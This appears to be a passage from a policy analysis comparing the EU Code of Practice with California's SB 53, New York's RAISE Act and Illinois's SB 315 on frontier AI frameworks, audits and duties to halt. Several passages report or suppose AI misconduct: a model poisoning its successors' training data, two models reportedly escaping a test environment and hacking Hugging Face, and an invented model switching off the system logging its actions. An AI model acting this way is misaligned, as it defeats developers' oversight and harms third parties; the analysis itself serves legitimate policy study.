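| --- | --- | --- |
| What tiers measure | Capabilities, behavioural tendencies, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates, or a combination | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
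| The tier each scale must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable, "particularly in the absence of" safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Outside reference points | Criteria must align with best practices that recognised international bodies or expert groups endorse, or with AI Office guidance | No such requirement for the criteria |
| Conditions for stopping | The Framework must describe when the company will not proceed and how it would stop | The Framework need not list them, although Measure 4.2 restricts when a company may proceed |
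| Risk estimates | In numbers where possible and appropriate | In numbers or words |
| Safety margin | Applies to whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | Applies to the whole verdict on a model |

The most important change is the removal of the "unacceptable" tier, which was the closest the Code came to a red line, although each company would have drawn its own. In the drafters' example for cyber offence, which they did not endorse, a model reached this tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation for no more than human experts would cost. The example required security measures that did not yet exist to be in place before a model reached the tier. A company that adopted the example would therefore have had to admit in its own Framework that it could not yet safely build such a model. In another example, the tier was defined by a model sabotaging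 its successors by poisoning their training data, and the developer had to keep every model below it. The final text contains no example tiers.

METR, which tests AI models, wrote a template *Safety and Security Framework* for companies based on each version of the Code. The earlier template opens with a section on "Known unacceptable risks". The later one, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which METR updated in August to follow the final Code, opens with the risk assessment process and has a section on timelines to higher tiers.

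However, the third draft would not have forced a company to stop at any particular point. Because of the words "particularly in the absence of" safeguards, a company could define a tier as unacceptable only for an unprotected model. The draft's main commitment on the subject was also weaker. It used the comparison with the criteria to "inform" the decision to proceed, whereas signatories to the final text commit to basing that decision on the result. The final text also improves on the draft by widening the safety margin. The new freedom it gives companies is mostly in deciding what counts as acceptable.

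Hugging Face, which shares models openly, had welcomed the measure in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft, because it would make the process behind release decisions more transparent. The final text keeps much of that transparency towards the AI Office.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

CSET accepts that developers still choose how much risk to impose on everyone else, but argues that they must choose in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance when a release decision approaches. A company with a finished model and a competitor about to launch has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, and an earlier commitment makes it harder to do so.

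How much harder depends on how early the company commits. A signatory must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company that has only just notified the Commission could therefore write its criteria while test results come in. The company in the invented example could learn that its model completes 46 break-ins and then decide to start the third tier at 70. The third draft called the criteria "pre-defined", but the final text does not. The reply is more convincing for a company's later models, because the company must judge them by a Framework that already exists. It may still update the Framework if it records why.

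Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify its criteria to a regulator by showing how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. Defenders of the Code can also cite this duty, but the Code defines acceptable risk only through the criteria the company writes. The AI Office has no numerical limit like the one British nuclear regulators use. A company might borrow a limit from another industry, or argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already on sale, and the measure rules out neither argument.

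The AI Office would have to rely on more general terms. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Frameworks must be "state of the art", which means going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. These terms give officials some leverage, especially because officials can read every signatory's Framework unredacted. If one company's cyber tier starts at 60 break-ins and another's at 90 on a similar test, officials can ask the second company to explain the difference. But that company may be able to keep its tier if it argues well, because "state of the art" is easier to apply to a testing method than to a choice about how much danger to tolerate.

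Comparing companies is also harder in practice than in this example. GovAI found that developers' biological risk evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that the existing requirements leave companies "considerable discretion". The comparable scale in the second draft would have made such comparisons easier.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) goes further and argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and in Martino Lena's view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That last claim is only partly right for signatories, because the Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of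 key decisions in its risk assessment and provide them to the AI Office on request. These duties let officials see many of the choices but give them no standard for judging those choices.

The value of the justification therefore depends on how closely it is scrutinised. The drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, recruit much more aggressively and pay technical staff more. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

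The Commission could also narrow the companies' choices by explaining what it considers appropriate. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment about who manages risk inside a company, with a detailed checklist. A similar document on acceptance criteria could recommend tests, starting points for tiers and minimum safety margins. It would not require a new law, and signatories have already recognised that the chapter must be interpreted in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act.

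## California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

SB 53 added section 22757.12(a) to California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" give the law most of its force because they turn a company's own plan into a legal obligation. The law has no counterpart to the EU Code's acceptance criteria, so a developer does not have to state how much risk is acceptable or justify its answer to an agency.

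### What the framework has to contain

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Several are organisational, such as its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights and its internal governance. Four concern the decision to go ahead with a model:

- how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
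- how it applies safeguards in light of the results;
- how it reviews those results, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company chooses which capabilities to test for, which score counts as dangerous and what to do if a model reaches it. It has to explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but no clause forbids the release if it finds them inadequate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In the act's findings, the Legislature gives its aim as more transparency and adds that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the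 act does not require them to do so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could lawfully declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. This probably goes too far, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the state can fine a company that fails to publish a "compliant document". A page dismissing the risks is not a protocol for mitigating them, and the act directs courts to interpret it liberally. But the minimum is very low. A company that ran one short test on each model and blocked a few dozen words would have protocols of a sort. The group's other main complaint is correct. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a serious catastrophic risk that it discovers in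 a model already on sale, unless the company's own framework promises that it will.

The duty to follow the framework is much firmer. Under section 22757.15, a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, even if no one is harmed. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law does not specify a company's standards or methods, but requires the company to follow the ones it sets out. This goes further than Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) suggests. It gives SB 53 two points out of five for governance and finds that the law only requires developers to describe their practices.

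Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a release that breaks three promises counts once or three times. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a short report on it, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaching these duties.

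### Catastrophic risk, element by element

A framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines how much of a company's activity the law reaches. Under the statute, a risk has to meet every element of the definition, including both the scale of harm and the kind of conduct, though the Future of Privacy Forum lists these two as alternatives.

| Element of the definition | An invented danger that fails it |
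| --- | --- |
| The risk is foreseeable and material | A chain of events that no competent developer could have anticipated |
| It comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model | Terrorists use only a model trained with 10^25 operations |
| The company's activity will materially contribute to the harm | The model's only role is to translate a bus timetable for the attackers |
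| The harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | An explosion kills 50 people and destroys $900 million of property |
| All of it arises from a single incident | A model carries out 60 unrelated thefts of $20 million each |
| In that incident, the model does one of three listed things | A hospital's model miscalculates doses and 60 patients die |

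Because the definition includes storing and using a model, it covers the theft of weights from a company's servers and accidents before release.

The first of the three listed items is a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The statute does not define "expert-level", but the committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

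The second is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that wrecked $2 billion of equipment, the attack would appear to fall outside this definition because the gang was supervising the model, although the same attack by a model acting alone would fall inside it. The EU Code's category of cyber offence has no condition about human oversight. A framework written only to satisfy SB 53 could therefore leave out hacking by people who use AI as a tool, a danger that developers' voluntary policies cover.

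The third is evading the control of the developer or user. It doesn't require a weapon or a crime, but the thresholds for deaths and damage still apply.

The definition also has exclusions, one of which lets a company leave out the risk from information that its model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This would cover a passage that the model repeats from a textbook, but probably not its explanation of why a particular experiment failed. A company cannot use this exclusion to ignore a danger merely because a competitor's model provides the same information. However, its framework can still treat that danger as acceptable because the competitor's model is already available.

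Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US armed forces lawfully had a model carry out a cyberattack by itself, the developer would not have to plan for the damage. The exclusion does not cover California's agencies or foreign governments. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a company's framework promised filters on every model and a Pentagon contract required a model without them, the contract would prevail.

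The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It mostly repeats the main definition's requirement of material contribution and applies it to models built into larger products.

### Reports and statements

A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and outsiders can check its framework against that report. The report must give basic information such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that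 developers usually publish with a model.

The company must summarise only assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework, so if the framework provides for no test of a given danger, the company has no result to summarise. It can also publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

A company does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. Industry groups still objected to the final arrangement because they thought the reports were too frequent and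 feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but later argued that the law's rules on unreleased models were too weak. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The next month, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to tighten security throughout development. An executive at another AI company thought such rules might be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

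SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban appears to cover interviews and blog posts, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely denied a risk without looking at the test results would meet the first condition but probably fail the second.

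Companies may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Attorney General would have to get them another way, such as during a lawsuit.

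### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know whether a company has kept its promises. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate it. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers such dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

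Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to the alleged retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

These protections are strong but cover few people. A covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, so outside specialists hired to attack a company's models are not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

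Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects people who report legal violations. SB 53 makes that protection more useful, because before SB 53 a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law. But an engineer outside the safety team may have no protection when reporting a danger that involves no legal violation, and the vaguer the company's framework, the more such dangers there are.

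### Three invented companies

Alder, Birch and Cedar are large frontier developers, and each is about to release a model.

Under Alder's vague framework, a safety committee will "consider biological risks and apply appropriate mitigations". In Alder's tests, the new model greatly helps science graduates make a pathogen. The committee discusses the results for an hour, adds a simple filter and approves the release. Alder has complied with its framework. It must summarise the test results in its transparency report, although it might redact some of them on public safety grounds.

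The Attorney General would have a better case against Alder's framework than against the release, because the law requires a description of how the company defines its thresholds and the framework arguably contains none. Alder could reply that it defines them case by case. Even if the state won, the penalty would be for an inadequate framework, not for the release.

Suppose a developer called Birch publishes a strict framework, promising not to release a model until two outside teams have each spent four weeks trying to defeat its filters. A competitor then announces a launch, and Birch releases its model when one team has finished but the other has two weeks left. Even if the filters hold and nobody is hurt, Birch has violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework, although the law did not require it to hire outside teams.

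If Birch's transparency report claims that the company followed its framework, Birch has probably also made a false statement. Admitting the shortcut would avoid this second violation but would not excuse the first. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation, but the law has no such grace period.

Cedar's framework has detailed thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for loss of control. During testing, Cedar's model switches off the system that records its actions. Cedar releases the model anyway, and nothing in its framework prohibits the release. The statute requires a description of the thresholds "used by" the developer but does not clearly require a threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk.

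The Attorney General could point out that the definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control, and that a framework must address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Saying nothing would therefore be hard to defend, but Cedar could probably satisfy these provisions with a few paragraphs about monitoring, without adopting a threshold. It would not have to write even that much about a danger outside the definition, such as mass manipulation of voters. If Cedar told journalists that the model had never interfered with oversight, it would risk violating the ban on false statements.

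### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Birch is the most careful of the three companies and the only one that has clearly broken the law. The case against SB 53's central duty is that it could penalise other careful companies in the same way. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will see a possible violation in every number and deadline, and very little risk in a phrase such as "appropriate mitigations". If companies respond by removing the numbers, the public will have less information than it had when the policies were voluntary.

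The fines alone give companies little reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose a framework contains ten of them, the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, and the state punishes half of the breaches with the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected cost is $250,000 a year, or 0.05% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would have raised the expected cost to $2.5 million. The low maximum also gives companies less reason to keep the promises they make. They probably worry more about their reputation, since breaking a state safety law looks worse than missing a voluntary target.

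A dispute in February 2026 showed how ambiguity can help a company. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for the first time treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a High-capability model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

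In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also operate independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

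OpenAI published that version of its framework before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause this ambiguity. But the ambiguity became a possible legal defence once the framework was binding. OpenAI was also exposed to the accusation only because it had named a level of cyber capability and attached safeguards to it. The Midas Project would have had very little basis for a similar accusation against a company with a framework like Alder's.

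Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in separate voluntary policies. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and can promise more in its Responsible Scaling Policy than it expects the state to enforce. Keeping the two documents separate does not show that Anthropic made its legal commitments vague, since the compliance framework has capability tiers and covers sabotage and loss of control. The Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy is also a "frontier AI framework", because the statute defines the term by a document's content, not its title.

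Defenders of the law reply first that publicity discourages vague frameworks. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare them, and a company with an empty one may look worse than its competitors. Companies do write thresholds without legal pressure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy in METR's first survey, in August 2024, used them. But these policies carried no legal penalty at the time, and years of poor marks from outside reviewers have not made all of them precise. Anthropic argues more convincingly that publicity stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. This protects existing promises more than it encourages new ones.

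The ban on false statements has a similar limit, because it works well for facts but less well for judgements. Alder cannot claim that its model failed a test that it passed, however vague its framework is. But it is hard to prove that a mitigation was not "appropriate", and a company that reasonably believed it was can invoke the good-faith exception.

Whistleblowers are a better answer, because a covered employee can report a serious danger even if the company has fully complied with its framework. A member of Alder's safety team could tell the Attorney General about the committee's hour-long discussion, and the Attorney General could pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. But SB 53 does not penalise the danger itself, so the state could fine the company only for a false statement, a broken promise or an inadequate document.

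The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a test score into a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company avoid choosing one. A legislature could require every framework to contain a measurable threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk and let the companies set the numbers. Alder and Cedar would then both have to rewrite their frameworks.

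California may be able to make frameworks somewhat more specific without a new statute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one choice the state must make in implementing SB 53. The law gives no agency the power to write binding rules on this, but the Attorney General can decide which documents to challenge as non-compliant. A successful case against a framework like Alder's would make vague wording a legal risk too.

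## What New York and Illinois added: registration, rulemaking and audits

New York's amended RAISE Act gives a state office the power to make binding rules, which no California agency has. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028. Otherwise the two states copied most of California's text, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the list of ten subjects a framework must cover. In all three states, the developer still sets its own capability thresholds.

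### How three states came to share a text

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, in June 2025. It required yearly independent audits, protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Amendments in March 2026 removed these provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

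Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memo to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced most of the bill with California's wording.

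Illinois adopted an audit requirement two months after New York dropped its own. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models.

The American Enterprise Institute treats the three laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ mainly in how the state supervises these duties:

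| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
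| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### New York's closer supervision

The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the words "in detail". This could matter to a company such as Alder, the invented developer whose framework says only that a committee will "apply appropriate mitigations". New York's Attorney General would only have to show that this description lacks detail, while California's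 would have to argue that it is not a description at all. A company that sets its threshold very high still complies in New York if it explains the threshold thoroughly.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. Both states require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and the act does not specify which applies. If a company learns the facts on a Monday and its incident committee reaches a decision on Friday, the deadline could be Thursday or the following Monday. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by counting only from the point of reasonable belief.

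New York's higher penalty for repeat violations would affect a company like Birch, which broke its framework and then claimed to have followed it. If a court counted the false claim as a subsequent violation, Birch could owe up to $4 million in New York and up to $2 million in California.

Employees in New York have less protection than in California. A member of Alder's safety team who reported the committee's decision to New York's Attorney General would have to rely on other laws for protection, because the RAISE Act provides none. The Attorney General's office has nevertheless sought such reports. In September 2026 it publicised a portal for technology workers who have information about dangerous AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

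That hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who became deputy director of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. DIGIT receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of models, and can share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes an existing platform for sharing them between states.

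Large frontier developers pay fees that cover the office's operating costs. Each must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The act does not specifically require information about thresholds or test results, although DIGIT decides the statement's form and may ask for more.

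DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and to draft policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, which was still hiring. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework. DIGIT can impose smaller penalties for missing or false registrations and unpaid fees.

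New York may also begin testing models itself. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced a state centre that will run "independent" tests of frontier systems and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give such a centre their unreleased models, so the centre would need their consent to test a model before release.

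### Whether New York's office could set thresholds

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act authorises DIGIT to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". Examples include information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office.

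DIGIT could most easily use this power to regulate how companies state their thresholds. For example, it could make a rule that a framework is not "in detail" unless it names a test and a result for each kind of catastrophic risk. Alder would then have to replace its vague promise with something measurable. Cedar, the invented company with no threshold for loss of control, would have to adopt one or challenge the rule. The legislature's findings would help DIGIT defend the rule, because they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

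Requiring every company to run the same test would be harder to justify. Suppose DIGIT told developers to report how many more steps science graduates complete in a harmless stand-in exercise when they use a model instead of a search engine. DIGIT could call this a reporting requirement, but a company might object that the office can only demand information that already exists. If the rule survived, officials could compare companies' models on a common scale, which the EU's AI Office lacks.

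DIGIT can probably decide how precisely a company must state its threshold, but not how high the threshold may be. A rule that prohibited the release of any model that more than doubled the graduates' score would therefore probably exceed its power. The act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them, and no provision makes a release unlawful because of a test result. DIGIT could reply that the examples in section 1429 are not exhaustive and that a limit would promote safety. But those examples all concern information, and the legislature deliberately removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases from the same act.

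DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include any changes to the act that it recommends, so it can use them to ask the legislature for more power. In September, Hochul suggested that the state could look beyond disclosure and investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported.

### Illinois's auditors

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

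The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm already paid to test a developer's models may also audit that developer. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no state agency licenses auditors or approves the choice. An auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year has some reason to be lenient, and the act does not require developers to change auditors.

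Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has long-established standards that specify in detail what evidence an auditor needs. Frontier AI safety has no comparably settled standards, so the first auditors will have to develop much of their method themselves. They must describe that method in their reports, which will at least let outsiders compare audits.

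The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which means the auditor may see evidence that these officials do not.

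### What the auditor judges

The auditor reviews compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting, registration and the treatment of whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore consider a failure to report an incident only if it also broke a promise in the company's framework or another duty in section 10. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* more accurately describes the audit as limited to the framework requirements, while Latham & Watkins describes the test too broadly, as whether a developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements.

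Fortune (2026) describes the auditor's job as checking whether developers comply with their own policies. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. But the act does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are low enough or whether a model is safe to release. The recommendations it requires are about how the company can better ensure compliance.

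The three invented companies show the difference this makes:

- **Alder:** the auditor could report that the safety committee had little authority or kept poor records, but would have no standard for calling its decision to release the model wrong.
- **Birch:** the auditor should find the unfinished outside test in the company's records and list it as a material deviation.
- **Cedar:** the auditor could question whether a framework without a threshold for loss of control is complete, but could not choose the threshold.

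Audits help most in cases like Birch's. In California, the state might learn about the unfinished test only from an employee, but Illinois requires an outside auditor to look for such breaches every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. However, those processes can work as intended and still approve a dangerous model if the company's threshold allows it.

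An unfavourable audit report carries no penalty of its own. The company pays a penalty for the underlying violation if the Attorney General sues, and the report could provide much of the evidence. Failing to have an audit is a separate violation.

Illinois also kept California's whistleblower rules and added to them. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts this as an Illinois improvement. The more useful additions are access to the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline and an amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act that protects employees outside the safety team who report violations of SB 315.

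Unlike New York, Illinois did not give its agency a general power to make rules. The agency can recommend changes to the legislature in yearly reports from 2029. It must also identify federal standards that companies may follow instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states have such provisions. New York's covers only incident reporting, while Illinois lets a qualifying federal standard replace compliance with the whole act, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

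Audits also give companies more reason to avoid precise promises, because an outsider will look for any they break. The earlier example framework, with ten precise promises, had an expected cost of $250,000 a year in California, assuming the state punished half of the breaches. If auditors found every breach and Illinois punished each at its maximum for repeat violations, the cost would be $1.5 million. A company could reduce that cost by keeping its promises more carefully or by making vaguer ones.

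New York's requirement for detail could discourage the second response, because companies will probably prefer to publish one framework for all three states. A company that did so would have to write its thresholds in enough detail to satisfy New York, and an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed them, although the company could still set them as high as it liked.

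## Whether any law requires a developer to halt

None of the laws in California, New York and Illinois forbids a developer to release a model because it is too dangerous. The European Union comes closer to requiring a halt. Companies that follow its Code of Practice promise to stop if they find a model's risk unacceptable, and the European Commission can press a developer to take a model off the market.

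A duty to halt is a legal obligation not to develop, release or keep offering a model when a stated condition is met. Lawmakers have tried four ways to impose one: banning releases above a certain level of risk, holding a company to its own criteria, letting a regulator demand a stop, and making permission to operate depend on a requirement such as registration.

| Form | Instrument | Who judges whether the condition is met | What a developer risks by going ahead | In force in December 2026? |
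| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban above a stated risk | California's SB 1047 | The developer, then a court | An injunction, and a penalty if the release causes harm or imminent danger | No, vetoed in 2024 |
| Ban above a stated risk | New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The developer, then a court | An injunction and up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations | No, replaced in March 2026 |
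| Stop under one's own criteria | Measure 4.2 of the EU Code | The developer | Breaking the Code, which may lead to an inquiry under the AI Act | Yes, for signatories |
| Stop under one's own criteria | SB 53, if a framework promises a halt | The developer, then a court | Up to $1 million | Yes |
| Regulator's demand | Article 93 of the AI Act | The Commission | A fine | Yes |
| Condition of operating | Section 1428 of New York's amended act | The state office, DIGIT | $1,000 a day | From 1 January 2027 |

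### Bans on unreasonable risk

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from using such a model themselves for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

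The bill's main penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the first penalty could reach $20 million. But the penalty applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a release was too risky but had not yet caused harm and posed no imminent threat, the Attorney General would have had to rely mainly on an injunction, a court order to stop.

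SB 1047 would also have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down. The shutdown had to cover the training run and every copy under the developer's control. This part of the bill let each company decide the conditions for a shutdown, but required it to describe them in detail in writing.

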